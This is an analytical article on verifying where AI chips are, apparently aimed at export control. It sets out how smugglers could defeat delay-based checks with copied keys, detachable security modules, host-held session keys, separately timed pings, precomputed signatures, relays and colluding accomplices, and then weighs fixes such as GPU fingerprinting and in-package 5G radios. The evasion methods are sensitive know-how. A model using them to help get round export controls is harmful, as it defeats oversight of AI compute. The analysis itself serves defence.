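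One line can serve many chips because a challenge and its signature are short messages. A smuggler with eight chips in Kaliningrad would pay between about $1,000 and $15,000 a month per chip in rent. With 10,000 chips, the size of the largest shipments Grunewald described, even the highest rent would be less than $12 a month per chip. The rent would deter few people equipping a data centre, though it would deter someone with a single server.

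IAPS has given different assessments of this threat. The 2024 paper says that renting dark fibre would probably not be hard for shell companies or hostile states, and that many may already have lines they could use at almost no extra cost. The IAPS follow-up says that attacks using dark fibre or satellites need significant resources and specialised knowledge, and that other checks might expose them. The rental prices support the earlier view, at least for large operations.

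A carrier also has to be willing to rent out a line across the border, which is doubtful between Russia and Poland, and the contract would leave a record. These obstacles may matter more than the cost. An American technology company would have much more to lose from the record than from the rent. A state that owned the cable would not need a carrier's consent or a rental contract.

The rent also rises with distance. At the same prices, a line from Shanghai to Osaka would cost between about $85,000 and $1.3 million a month, though undersea capacity may be priced quite differently. The line still could not meet a 10-millisecond limit. A line from Kaliningrad to Gdansk would be far cheaper and would add only about a millisecond to the reply.

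## What if the answer does not come from inside the chip?

Even over the fastest private line, a signal has to travel to the chip and back. But a smuggler who has a machine in Tokyo that can answer for a chip in Shanghai doesn't need a line between them, because the landmark then measures the delay to the machine.

Suppose that several devices could each turn a fresh challenge into a reply the verifier accepts, and that they are *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on from the landmark. The operator will use the closest one, so the round-trip time shows only that

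*t* ≥ 2 × min(*d*₁, *d*₂, …) / *v*

If a second device in Tokyo responds in place of the chip, the shortest possible round trip to Osaka over fibre falls from 13.6 milliseconds to about 4. A stricter delay threshold won't catch this, because the device is where the chip is supposed to be.

An operator could get such a device in at least five ways, some much easier than others. In each example below, the chip is in Shanghai but its papers list its location as Tokyo, and the arrows show the route of the messages.

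### A copied device key

- During the test: landmark in Osaka → proxy in Tokyo, which signs with the copied key → landmark in Osaka. The chip in Shanghai takes no part.

The verifier receives a valid signature on the right number in about the time an honest chip would take. Testing more often or from more landmarks will not reveal the copy.

Each chip needs its own key, which its circuits can use but no command can read out, and the manufacturer must destroy any copy it made, so that none exists outside the chip. Separate keys also limit the damage from a leak, because someone who extracts one key can impersonate only that chip, whereas a key shared across a product line would let them impersonate any chip in the line. The manufacturer needs a way to revoke any key it learns has leaked.

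Copies of a chip's key could also leak from the verifier. In the 5G scheme, the verifier holds a copy of every chip's key, so anyone who stole its records could answer for all the chips without opening any of them. With public-key signatures, the verifier stores only public keys, which cannot be used to sign.

### A key in a part that comes off

Many servers have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that stores keys and signs with them. It often sits on the motherboard, separate from the GPU. If the location check uses the TPM's key, the operator can send the GPU to Shanghai, leave the server in Tokyo, and still pass the check.

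- During the test: landmark in Osaka → security module in the Tokyo server, which signs → landmark in Osaka. The GPU takes no part.

The verifier receives a valid signature from a genuine, untampered module. Protecting the key against extraction doesn't help, because the smuggler can move the module, which takes far less skill than extracting the key.

To prevent this, the key has to be on the same piece of silicon that does the AI computing, or in a package that nobody can take apart without destroying the key. The certificate should identify the component that holds the key, so that the verifier can reject signatures from other parts of the server. Fingerprinting the chip or binding it to its chassis might add protection.

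Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose putting the AI chip, its memory and a second processor that signs on its behalf in one tamper-proof enclosure. Any attempt to open the enclosure would wipe the signing key and could permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. This would protect against copying and separation, but it requires new hardware, and the team expects that early versions may have to compromise on security.

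### A session key on the host

Signing every message with the device's long-term key can be slow, so many protocols use that key once to approve a temporary session key, then use the faster session key for everything else. This is a problem if the session key belongs to the host, the computer that controls the chip, because the operator can give the key to another computer in Tokyo.

- Before the test: chip in Shanghai → signed approval of a session key → computer in Tokyo.
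- During the test: landmark in Osaka → computer in Tokyo, which answers with the session key → landmark in Osaka.

The verifier can trace the reply to the session key and the session key to the chip, and every step is valid. The device key has never left the chip. Making session keys expire after an hour wouldn't help, because the landmark doesn't time the approval. The chip could stay in Shanghai and approve a new key every hour.

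NVIDIA's H100 uses a session key that the host also holds, though not for checking location. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) explains that the GPU and the customer's virtual machine, a self-contained software environment on the host, establish a shared key, which both use to encrypt the data that passes between them. If a location check also used this key, the reply could come from either the GPU or the virtual machine.

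A chip can safely approve a second key if that key also stays inside the chip. The verifier should therefore accept a timed reply only if it was made with a key that the chip's hardware does not release. The certificates must identify these keys, because the verifier cannot otherwise tell them apart from keys that a host may hold.

### Identity first, timing afterwards

- Before timing starts: landmark in Osaka → computer in Tokyo → chip in Shanghai, which signs → computer in Tokyo → landmark in Osaka.
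- During the timed pings: landmark in Osaka → computer in Tokyo → landmark in Osaka.

This is the separately timed ping described earlier. It is the easiest of the five arrangements for an operator because an ordinary computer can answer the ping.

A designer could easily introduce this weakness by adding pings to an existing attestation system. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* says that attestation typically happens once, at startup, so it adds no delay to later requests. That is reasonable for a customer who wants to know whether a GPU is genuine before trusting it with confidential data, but it doesn't show which machine answers a ping an hour later.

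Brody, Dziembowski and colleagues point out in *Position-Based Cryptography and Multiparty Communication Complexity* that a machine's proof of its position does not guarantee that later messages come from the same machine, because an intermediary could take over.

The landmark therefore has to time the signed reply itself for each measurement. Taking 20 measurements requires 20 challenges and 20 signatures. If the chip takes 10 milliseconds to sign each reply, signing takes a fifth of a second in total.

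### An answer prepared in advance

- Before the test: computer in Tokyo → guessed challenge → chip in Shanghai, which signs → computer in Tokyo, which stores the signature.
- During the test: landmark in Osaka → computer in Tokyo, which returns the stored signature → landmark in Osaka.

The operator can have the chip sign challenges in advance, then return the stored signature when the verifier sends a matching number. This works if the challenges follow a pattern, or if they are random but too short. A 16-bit challenge has 65,536 possible values, and a chip that signs one every 10 milliseconds could sign them all in about 11 minutes. A 128-bit challenge has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to sign in advance.

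The landmark also has to choose the number itself. In the procedure Nertney describes, whoever is checking a GPU runs NVIDIA's attestation software, which generates a random number of at least 128 bits. This works well for a customer checking a rented GPU. But if a smuggler ran the software and sent the result to a regulator, the smuggler would control the number and could have obtained the signature at any time.

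The chip also should not release anything beforehand that would let another machine finish the answer. Some signature schemes let a device do most of the calculation before it receives the message to be signed. This is harmless if the chip keeps the intermediate results and completes the signature itself.

### Where NVIDIA keeps the key

According to NVIDIA's documents, the identity key is in the GPU. For the H100, Nertney says the company burns a private key into fuses on each chip and destroys all other copies during manufacturing. NVIDIA gives a similar account of its newer Blackwell GPUs, and adds that the private key is never exposed to software, firmware or the host.

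The H100 signs its attestation reports with an attestation key that is separate from its identity key. The chip generates the attestation key at each full reset, and the identity key signs a certificate for it.

A small processor on the H100 itself signs the GPU's attestation messages, according to answers in a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*). Some boards also carry a separate security chip, which checks the GPU's firmware at startup and can attest to itself and to the contents of the board's flash memory. A location check should not accept that chip's signature in place of the GPU's, because the signature would show only where the security chip is.

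The signed report contains the random number and measurements of the GPU's hardware and software. NVIDIA's service checks the signature and the certificates, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates. It also stores each random number for 24 hours and rejects repeats. This prevents an operator from submitting the same report twice to the same server, but it does not set a deadline for the GPU's response.

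Nertney's account of how the GPU produces the report includes no measurement of travel time. But the signature covers the random number, so a landmark could choose that number, send it to the GPU and time how long the signed report takes to come back. The H100 therefore seems to have the main component of a sound check, even though NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool uses attestation only on newer chips.

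A full attestation report contains more than a location check needs, so a short signed reply would probably be faster. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie, who previously worked on firmware at Intel, says he doesn't think the necessary update would be much work for NVIDIA.

It is less clear how well the key would withstand attacks by an operator who owns the chip. NVIDIA designed its confidential-computing features to protect a customer's code and data from whoever runs the host. Nertney says the features protect against basic physical attacks, such as spying on the connections between components, but lists "sophisticated physical attacks" as out of scope. Those attacks matter for a location check because the smuggler can keep the chip for years and work on it in private.

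Petrie told AI Frontiers that the key is very small and difficult to remove. According to the article, removing it would take highly specialised tools, but this might not deter a motivated attacker. Researchers have recovered attestation keys from some kinds of trusted hardware, so a verifier should not treat extraction as impossible.

Extracting the key would also have to leave the chip working, since a smuggler gains nothing from a proxy for a GPU that no longer computes. Each H100 has its own key, so a smuggler with 10,000 GPUs would need 10,000 successful extractions. An attack that costs $5,000 a chip might be worthwhile for a few GPUs, but would cost $50 million for 10,000.

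### Proposed checks

According to the 2024 IAPS paper, the proof of identity should confirm that the replies the landmarks receive come from the real chip. This is the right requirement, but the paper doesn't work out how to meet it. It suggests a TPM "or a similar solution" for storing the key. Whether this is safe depends on the component, because a smuggler can separate a motherboard module from the GPU but can't remove a key stored in the GPU's own fuses.

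The IAPS follow-up, a short implementation outline, specifies "on-chip" TPMs for the chip's certificates, which would prevent that kind of separation. It also warns that the server's main processor (CPU), which would run the protocol for the GPU, must not be able to copy the GPU's credentials or use them remotely, and should only pass on messages the GPU has signed.

The order of the steps weakens this protection. The chip first proves its identity while opening an encrypted connection with TLS, the protocol that secures most websites. The landmarks then send their 20 or so pings, but the outline does not say that the GPU signs each reply. TLS uses a long-term key to sign only at the start of a connection and protects the rest with session keys. If the CPU ran TLS on the GPU's behalf, the CPU would normally hold those session keys.

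Taken literally, the outline leaves two of the gaps open, because a computer in Tokyo could hold the session keys and answer the pings. Applying the warning about signed messages to every timed reply would close both gaps. The text would need only a small change, but the GPU would have to sign 20 times instead of once.

The outline also says that newer products with the CPU and GPU close together offer extra security because they limit the distance between the two. This proximity helps only if the verifier can tell that the reply came from the CPU beside that particular GPU, since a computer elsewhere could also answer an unsigned ping.

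*The Chip Security Act* (2026), a policy paper that the location-technology company GeoComply published with the American Security Fund, an advocacy group, follows the same order. The chip signs a challenge with a key that the paper calls "unextractable". After the landmark validates the signature, a network of trusted servers pings the chip and times the round trips.

GeoComply recognises that a smuggler might route signals through a server near the chip's intended destination, but says it is physically impossible to make a chip appear closer than it is. In its example, a chip licensed for Malaysia should respond quickly to a server in Singapore. If the smuggler moved the chip to China but left a computer in Malaysia, that computer could forward the signature request to China and then answer the pings itself. The Singapore server would measure the short round trip expected of a chip in Malaysia.

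The IAPS follow-up similarly claims that proxies cannot defeat the system because they usually add delay. Both claims are right about an intermediary that forwards every timed message to the chip, but they don't address one that answers the pings itself. GeoComply's paper is an explanation for policymakers, not a protocol specification, and a finished product might well sign each reply, but buyers should ask whether it does.

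### Terrorist fraud

Terrorist fraud differs from mafia fraud in that the key holder willingly helps an accomplice near the verifier pass the timed test. The term usually implies that the key holder does not give the accomplice the long-term key, so the accomplice cannot repeat the fraud alone.

The Brands–Chaum protocol does not prevent a dishonest card holder from using an accomplice to pass the timed check. A card holder who could read the card's secret bits could send them to the accomplice beforehand. The accomplice would answer every timed challenge correctly, then forward the verifier's bits to the card holder, whose card would sign them.

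The Hancke–Kuhn protocol has the same weakness, because the card holder could give the accomplice both lists of prepared answers. One remedy is to design the lists so that anyone who has both can work out the long-term key. This may deter someone who wants to lend out a bank card only once, but it would not deter a chip smuggler, who has no reason to keep the key from the proxy.

A location check on a chip has to rely on the hardware because the operator is willing to cheat. The operator can get only what the chip's circuits release. If the circuits release only complete signatures on challenges that have already arrived, the operator has nothing useful to send to Tokyo in advance.

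### Two accomplices on either side of an empty site

In terrorist fraud, the key holder gives an accomplice limited help. *Position Based Cryptography* (Chandran, Goyal, Moriarty and Ostrovsky, 2009) considers accomplices who share everything, and proves that no protocol can then verify a position from message timing alone, however many servers take part.

Their theorem applies when position is the only credential, so an honest device has no secret key that the accomplices lack. For a simple example on a straight line, suppose two servers are 1,200 kilometres apart and a device claims to be halfway between them. The site is actually empty, but one accomplice is 100 kilometres to its left and the other is 100 kilometres to its right. Signals travel at fibre speed, 200 kilometres per millisecond, and calculations take no time.

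| Time | With an honest device at the site | With two accomplices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Each server sends a message | Each server sends a message |
| 2.5 ms | | Each accomplice receives the nearer server's message, keeps it and sends a copy to the other |
| 3 ms | The device receives both messages and replies | |
| 3.5 ms | | Each accomplice now has both messages and replies to the nearer server |
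| 6 ms | Both replies arrive | Both replies arrive |

The servers measure the same delays in both situations. Each accomplice is closer to its server than the site is, which saves half a millisecond in each direction. This adds up to exactly the millisecond the accomplices need to exchange messages across the 200 kilometres between them.

The general proof by Chandran and colleagues extends this attack to any number of servers in any number of dimensions. An accomplice sits on each straight line between a server and the site, all at the same distance from the site. Each accomplice forwards the messages it receives to the others, delaying the copies to nearby accomplices so that everyone has each message at the same moment. Each can then run a complete copy of the honest device's calculations and reply to the servers on its own line. Harder cryptographic problems don't help, because the accomplices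 only have to calculate what the honest device would.

The attack needs at most as many accomplices as there are servers. Brody and colleagues say it is unrealistic to assume an attacker couldn't deploy that many, because modern wireless devices are small and cheap.

The distance bound still holds. A reply after 6 milliseconds means that something within 600 kilometres of each server answered, and the accomplice is only 500 kilometres away. The mistake is assuming that the same device answered both servers.

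A chip smuggler with a copied key would not need an attack as elaborate as the one in the theorem. The verifier in the theorem checks only whether someone is at the claimed site, so a machine there would not be deceiving it. An export-control verifier checks whether a particular chip is there, so a single proxy at the site with the copied key is enough to deceive it. The theorem shows that the proxy doesn't even have to be at the site, and that adding landmarks will not make up for a leaked key.

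### Too much data to store

In *The Garden-Hose Game*, Buhrman, Fehr and colleagues (2011) note that the proof of Chandran and colleagues' theorem relies heavily on an accomplice's ability to store everything it receives and share it at the same time. Chandran and colleagues themselves avoided the theorem's conclusion by limiting how much an accomplice can store.

In the simplest version, again on a line, one server broadcasts a random string so long that the accomplices cannot store all of it. The other server sends a short key that specifies which bits to read. The servers time the two messages to arrive at the site together. A device there reads those bits as the string goes past and immediately sends them to the first server.

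An accomplice between the first server and the site sees the string before the key arrives, so it has to choose which bits to store without knowing which ones it will need. An accomplice on the other side of the site gets the key early, but the string reaches it only after passing the site, so its answer would be late.

Suppose the accomplices can keep half of the string and the key selects 128 random bits. They will have each selected bit half the time and can guess it otherwise, so their chance of getting any one bit right is three in four. Their chance of getting all 128 right is about one in 10 quadrillion. The proof also covers accomplices who compress or summarise the string instead of keeping half of it.

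*Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) calls this kind of storage limit "relatively hard to justify in practice". It would be even harder to justify for a data centre, because a 10-gigabit-per-second connection delivers only 1.25 gigabytes in a second, which an ordinary server can easily hold in memory.

Brody and colleagues point out that the original proof also assumes that an accomplice who receives several strings at once can process each one separately but cannot perform an arbitrary calculation on them together. They show that removing this assumption for the simplest protocols would solve a long-standing problem in communication complexity, the study of how much information people must exchange to calculate something.

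Buhrman and colleagues report a proof that no quantum scheme can be unconditionally secure either. Quantum messages had seemed promising because nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so an accomplice could not both keep a message and share it.

Chandran and colleagues mention a more practical solution in passing. The verifiers could give every device tamper-proof, unclonable hardware that contains a secret. They set this aside because they wanted position to be the only credential, but an AI chip with its own device key is supposed to be this kind of hardware. If the key exists only in the chip in Shanghai, accomplices in Japan cannot calculate the signature, however many there are. They have to send each challenge to Shanghai and wait for the answer.

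## Can the timed answer be tied to the chip itself?

The delay check that Avellar and Grunewald recommend identifies the chip using attestation features that existing chips have. If an operator copies the key out of a chip, the check locates the copy rather than the chip. Several research groups have therefore looked for ways to ensure that the chip itself gives the timed answer.

Their proposals help only if the landmark times the same reply that identifies the chip. According to *Quantifying pervasive authentication* (2009), most distance-bounding protocols send the cryptographic proof over an ordinary channel and time a separate, rapid exchange. The Hancke–Kuhn protocol does both over the timed channel. As *Association-based Privacy Attacks in Wireless Protocols* (2026) explains, the card calculates its timed answers from a shared key and a fresh number from each side, so a correct answer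 both identifies the card and limits how far away it can be. Separating the two is safe if something ties them together afterwards, like the final signature in the Brands–Chaum protocol, but not if one machine can prove the identity while another sends the timed replies.

### Recognising a GPU by how it was made

Tee and Happel worry that an owner with a focused ion beam or a laser-scanning microscope could extract the key. Their paper, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), proposes replacing it with a hardware fingerprint, a measurable physical trait particular to one chip. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work that has broken NVIDIA's confidential-computing features at low cost.

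Small variations in the wires and transistors make a part of one GPU slightly faster than the same part of another. In *DRAWNAPART* (2022), researchers used these differences to recognise website visitors by timing how long their GPUs took to draw a series of points. Readings from the same device varied with measurement noise and with whatever else the device was doing.

Tee and Happel's test is a race inside the GPU:

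1. Before the sale, the manufacturer or verifier runs the test on the chip with many different starting numbers, called seeds, and records the results.
2. After the sale, a landmark sends the chip one of those seeds. It determines which threads (small streams of work) take part in each round and how long each one waits.
3. In every round, one thread from each of the GPU's processor units tries to add one to a shared counter, and records the value it found there. The order in which the threads reach the counter depends on the seed and on the physical differences between chips.
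4. The GPU returns the recorded values. The verifier compares them with the registered result for that seed and checks how long the reply took.

The design passes the single-exchange test because the fingerprint is itself the timed answer. A fresh seed also prevents an operator from storing a fingerprint, moving the chip and resending the stored fingerprint.

Tee and Happel tried the method on 24 rented NVIDIA H200 GPUs, running it ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. They used eight of every ten runs as the registered record and tried to recognise the GPU from the other two. The closest registered fingerprint came from the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they used the better match from a pair of runs, it came from the right GPU every time, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

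This is a good result for a program that needs no new hardware, but the task was easier than the verifier's. The experiment matched each fingerprint to the most similar of 24 registered GPUs. A verifier also has to detect when a GPU is not in its register, such as a decoy that a smuggler leaves in Tokyo, so it needs a limit on how poor a match to accept. Runs on the same GPU occasionally differed a lot, which makes that limit harder to set. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether a fingerprint stays the same after shipping or a restart, at different temperatures or over a GPU's working life.

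Registration could also take a long time. The verifier should use each seed only once, and eight runs for each seed take about 23 seconds. A chip that answers one challenge a day for five years needs 1,825 seeds, which would take nearly 12 hours to register. At one challenge an hour, registration would take nearly 12 days. The verifier would then have to guard the register, because anyone who stole it could return the recorded fingerprints without having the GPU.

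### Could another machine imitate the fingerprint?

Tee and Happel say their protocol is secure only if nobody can run the test faster than expected or simulate the chip well enough to answer in time without it. They have not shown that either is impossible. They developed the test by trial and error, without knowing in detail how the chip works internally, and think establishing its security would probably take several rounds of trying to break it.

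A smuggler could not realistically record every answer in advance. With 32-bit seeds, one GPU would need nearly 400 years to run every seed. A more plausible attack would use a large sample of answers to build a model that predicts the rest. Because the smuggler owns the chip, it can collect that sample in private.

Tee and Happel suggest developing many different tests as a partial defence, so that a smuggler who had defeated all the known ones could not be sure the next challenge would use one of them. That might deter some smugglers, but the verifier would have to register each chip's answers to the secret tests before the sale too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a similar caution from Arslan that identifying chips by physical variations needs more research on security and feasibility.

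### From running time to distance

The landmark's clock measures the travel time and the 2.9 seconds of computing together. If the verifier treated 2.9 seconds as travel time, the distance bound would be 290,000 kilometres, about three-quarters of the way to the Moon. The verifier therefore has to subtract an expected running time.

As with signing time, variation in the running time matters more than its length. If honest runs take between 2.895 and 2.905 seconds, the 10-millisecond difference can hide a relay of 1,000 kilometres. Tee and Happel recognise the problem, but they give only an approximate running time of 2.9 seconds and no measurement of how much it varies.

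The smuggler could also create spare time by improving the program or overclocking the GPU (running it above its rated speed). The time saved this way increases with the length of the computation. A 1% gain would save 29 milliseconds and hide a 2,900-kilometre relay, more than twice the distance from Osaka to Shanghai.

A shorter test would reduce the danger, but may identify chips less reliably. In *LockedApart*, Laor and Oren fingerprinted GPUs by recording the order in which threads acquired a shared lock. On six identical computers with NVIDIA GTX 1650 GPUs, this took roughly a tenth of a second or less, 16 times faster than the DrawnApart method. It was also more accurate than DrawnApart, but picked the right machine at most about 60% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The comparison with the H200 results is only rough, because Laor and Oren wanted to expose a privacy risk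 in web browsers and used older consumer GPUs and a different way of matching fingerprints.

### The B200 and the port on its host

The earlier study that placed a rented B200 within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre used another kind of fingerprint, a map of memory delays inside the GPU. Its program measured how long each of the GPU's processor units took to read from each region of memory. The delay depends on where the unit is because the reads cross a network inside the chip.

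The map was very stable, with a median fluctuation of 0.09 clock cycles during six hours of full load on an RTX 5090, a consumer GPU. The pattern also reveals the type of chip. A B200 consists of two pieces of silicon with 74 active processor units each, and a read that crosses from one to the other takes an extra 30 cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds. The older H200 and V100 have different patterns, so a cloud company would find it hard to pass one off as a B200.

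The evidence that the map can identify an individual chip is weaker. It distinguished two NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs with 100% accuracy, but they were different models. The researchers deferred to earlier work on fingerprinting for telling apart two GPUs of the same model.

The network timings also ruled out all 11 decoy sites, other places where the server might have been. The researchers put the map and the network timings in one certificate and claim that the fingerprint fixes network timing's vulnerability to relays.

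The claim fails because the timings located whatever answered at a port on the host computer, and that did not have to be the GPU. A smuggler could run the fingerprint program on the real B200 in Shanghai while a computer in Tokyo answered at the port. The fingerprint would be correct, the timings would point to Tokyo, and the 11 decoys would still fail. Cryptography can prevent later changes to the certificate, but it cannot show that two measurements in the same file came from the same machine.

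To close the gap, a landmark would have to send the GPU a fresh instruction and time how long the resulting map takes to come back. A full snapshot of a B200 takes about 2.5 seconds, so a 1% variation in running time would hide the delay added by a 2,500-kilometre relay. Measuring only a small part of the map would be quicker but would presumably give less information about which chip produced it.

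The method is better suited to its original purpose. It lets a cloud customer, who can run a program on the rented machine, check that the GPU is the model on the invoice and that the location is plausible. The researchers accept that NVIDIA's own attestation is stronger where available.

Timed computing puzzles are even weaker evidence of which chip answered. Monfared and colleagues set GPUs tasks such as large matrix multiplications, which a slower processor could not finish in time. A correct answer suggests that a powerful GPU produced it, but another GPU of the same model could have done so. They describe their measurements as "heuristic indicators of usage, not as proofs". Their procedure also allows for subtracting network delay from each result, which would remove the information a location check needs.

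Puzzles could still make a proxy more expensive. An ordinary computer in Tokyo could no longer answer for a GPU in Shanghai, and a single GPU in Tokyo could not answer for a thousand in Shanghai if the verifier challenged them all at once.

### A radio inside the chip's package

Rajaraman and colleagues still use a key but shorten the path to it. Their 5G scheme puts a radio, a cryptographic engine and an interlock (a circuit that can stop the GPU from computing) in the same package as the GPU. The challenge travels by radio to the package, bypassing the host's operating system, its network card and the management processor on the circuit board. If the radio were on a separate card, a smuggler could leave the card in Tokyo and connect it to the GPU over a longer link.

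The verifier times the same message that identifies the chip. At a random moment, the verifier sends a fresh number through the base station. The chip replies with its identity, a packet number and the identity of the base station serving it, and protects all of this with a code that only a holder of the session key can compute. The verifier checks the code, the packet number, the base station and the round-trip time, and rejects the reply if any is wrong.

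The verifier exposes a false base station by comparing its identity with the phone company's records. A false station cannot create its own record because it lacks the certificate needed to join the company's network. The verifier looks up a stored copy of the record after the reply arrives, so the comparison does not add to the measured time.

The phone company also measures distance. A base station works out how long each device's signal takes to reach it and tells the device how early to transmit. The verifier can check that this correction, called the timing advance, fits the size of the cell. But if a relay collects the chip's messages in Shanghai and sends them from a transmitter in Tokyo, the timing advance depends on the station's distance to that transmitter. Only the round-trip time of the protected reply includes the journey to Shanghai. According to Rajaraman and colleagues, a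 relay that forwarded the radio signal itself would alter the timing advance, so this check might catch it.

A smuggler who extracted the chip's keys, including those for its 5G subscription, could still defeat the scheme by giving them to a proxy at the approved site, which could then connect to the right station and answer on time. Rajaraman and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the package resists tampering. The interlock does prevent the simpler evasion of cutting the radio link and continuing to compute, because the chip's permission to run then expires.

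They have tested only part of the design, and only in simulation.

| Part of the design | How far they tested it |
|---|---|
| Radio, cryptographic engine and interlock in one package | Assumed, on the grounds that current packaging methods could do it |
| Timed reply over low-latency 5G | Simulated, with one chip in each cell |
| Sending without first asking permission, and shorter transmission slots | Specified but not simulated |
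| Key exchange with signatures from both sides | Specified; the simulation used a different exchange without signatures |
| Temporary permission to compute | Applied afterwards to the simulated reply times |
| Phone company's record and timing advance | Specified but not simulated |

The untested phone-company record matters most for relays, because the earlier estimates of how far a relay could reach assume that its messages pass through the approved base station, and the record is what ensures this. If the phone company's update were late or missing, the verifier would take longer to discover that a chip had moved to another cell. The verifier also has to trust the company, though a long relay would still add delay even if the record were false.

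Rajaraman and colleagues treat hardware fingerprints as evidence of which chip is answering and as a complement to their own location check. That fits what Tee and Happel measured, but they also proposed timing the fingerprint. Running the two checks separately would have the same flaw as the B200 study. The real GPU in Shanghai could supply its fingerprint over an ordinary connection while a proxy in Tokyo, holding copies of the GPU's keys, answered the radio challenge.

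### Tying a virtual machine to one server

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking which building a machine is in instead of how far away it is. The method, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), lets a remote user confirm that a confidential virtual machine is running in a known cloud company's data centre. A confidential virtual machine is a software environment whose memory the processor encrypts, so whoever runs the host cannot read it.

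The processor signs a report of what the virtual machine is running, but the report contains no evidence of where the processor is. This is a weakness because researchers with physical access have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, and some attacks on the memory connection needed less than $1,000 of equipment. A user therefore wants the server to be somewhere an attacker cannot attach such equipment.

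A dishonest host can assemble its evidence from two machines. It runs the virtual machine on a server it physically controls and obtains a report from that server's processor. It then forwards the request for a security-module quote to an honest server in a reputable data centre. The quote is a signed record of the software that server loaded at startup. Both documents are genuine and can include the user's fresh number. If the two servers run the same software, their records also match. Rezabek and colleagues call this a mix-and-match proxy attack.

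In the stronger version of DCEA, for a customer who rents a whole server, the evidence forms a chain:

1. As the server starts, its hardware records the software it loads in the physical security module, the TPM described earlier.
2. A software version of the module, which serves the virtual machine, creates a signing key that works only while those records match an approved setup. The physical module signs a statement that vouches for this key.
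3. The virtual machine puts a digest of the matching public key in the report that the processor signs.
4. The verifier checks that the digest and the software records match, that the evidence is fresh, and that the cloud company has certified the physical module.

The certificate identifies the server, and the other links are meant to show that the rest of the evidence came from that server. Matching software records are not enough to show this because, as Rezabek and colleagues point out, two servers with identical software produce identical records. The link depends on the restricted signing key, its digest in the processor's report, and the approved host software. Rezabek and colleagues formally prove that evidence that passes all the checks comes from one physical platform, assuming the attacker controls the host's software but cannot tamper with its hardware.

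DCEA does not measure distance. The verifier uses the fresh number to confirm that the evidence is recent, but sets no deadline based on how far a signal could travel. Timing the existing messages would not help much. In tests, a quote took about 0.55 seconds from a physical module and 0.3 seconds from a software one, both well above the 0.2 seconds beyond which a delay cannot rule out any location on Earth. The physical module's response time also varied more, which Rezabek and colleagues link to its built-in protections against timing attacks.

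DCEA proves provenance, meaning that a particular cloud company has certified the server as its own. A verifier must still trust the company to keep the server where it says it is. The certificate may name a region, but that entry would not change if someone moved the server. Rezabek and colleagues assume that the company guards its buildings and that any hardware leaving them no longer holds sensitive keys. They argue that a cloud company would lose more in reputation and future revenue by tampering than it could gain.

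That argument is reasonable for a bank that runs its software on Google's servers. It is much weaker for export controls, where the cloud company may be the suspected smuggler. A shell company in Malaysia has little reputation to lose, and it physically controls the hardware, which the proof assumes an attacker cannot do.

The prototype also leaves out the GPU. It ran on Google Cloud and linked a virtual machine on an Intel processor to the security module in the same server, so it has the same weakness as any key that an operator can separate from the GPU. An export-control version would have to add the GPU's own signed report to the chain.

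Combining the delay check with the chain of evidence would also require a quick reply that the landmark could time. If the GPU signed each challenge with a key identified in the chain of evidence, the delay would limit how far away the key could be, and the evidence would show which server the key belonged to. Rezabek and colleagues have not designed or tested this combination.

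## What evidence besides timing can expose a relay or proxy?

If a proxy in Tokyo holds the Shanghai chip's key, its replies are correct and arrive on time, so better clocks won't expose it. They also won't expose a relay short enough to fit within the timing slack. But a verifier can look for evidence that the real chip is running somewhere else, and that the Tokyo site isn't the data centre full of GPUs it is supposed to be.

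### Routes, providers and electricity

A traceroute from a landmark in Osaka to a relay in Tokyo ends at the relay, because the relay contacts Shanghai over a separate connection. A trace to a key-holding proxy or an honest chip in Tokyo would end there too. At most, the trace might show that the address belongs to a VPN company and not to the data centre on the export licence. The operator can avoid this by putting the intermediary in that data centre.

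The site's internet provider can record when the site exchanges messages with other addresses, even if the operator encrypts everything. With a relay, a message would leave for Shanghai just after every challenge, and another would arrive from Shanghai just before every reply. After a few hundred checks, this pattern would be hard to explain innocently. A smuggler could hide it by sending a constant stream of meaningless data, or by renting a line from another provider. A key-holding proxy doesn't contact Shanghai during the test, so the provider's records wouldn't expose it.

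Electricity records could help expose both relays and proxies. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 1,000 of them should use several hundred kilowatts when busy, whereas one ordinary server could relay messages for them all. The operator might explain low power use by saying the chips were idle, or raise it by filling the site with older GPUs.

### Where commercial VPN servers really were

Databases that match internet addresses to places are poor evidence of location. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *How to Catch when Proxies Lie*, used ping times to estimate the locations of 2,269 servers that seven VPN and proxy services advertised as being spread across 222 countries and territories. About a third of the servers were definitely not in the advertised country, and another third might not have been. Many were in countries where hosting is cheap and reliable, such as Germany and the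 Netherlands. The databases still tended to agree with the advertised locations.

Delay worked well here because the researchers wanted to locate the VPN server itself. An export-control verifier wants to locate a chip, which may be far from the server it communicates through. If a key-holding proxy were in Tokyo, the same method would correctly locate the proxy but wouldn't show where the chip is.

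*VerLoc* (2021) tested delay checks on several thousand computers in a decentralised network by having randomly chosen pairs time each other. The median error was 60 kilometres, which is accurate enough to check most claims about which country a computer is in. In simulations where up to 20% of the computers were malicious, the method resisted false claims and located the honest computers correctly in 90% of cases.

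### Comparing many chips

A smuggler with 1,000 chips needs 1,000 convincing replies, which a verifier can compare. A shared internet address is weak evidence of a relay or proxy, because honest data centres often put many machines behind one address. Near-identical delays are also weak evidence, because chips in the same building share a connection to the landmark.

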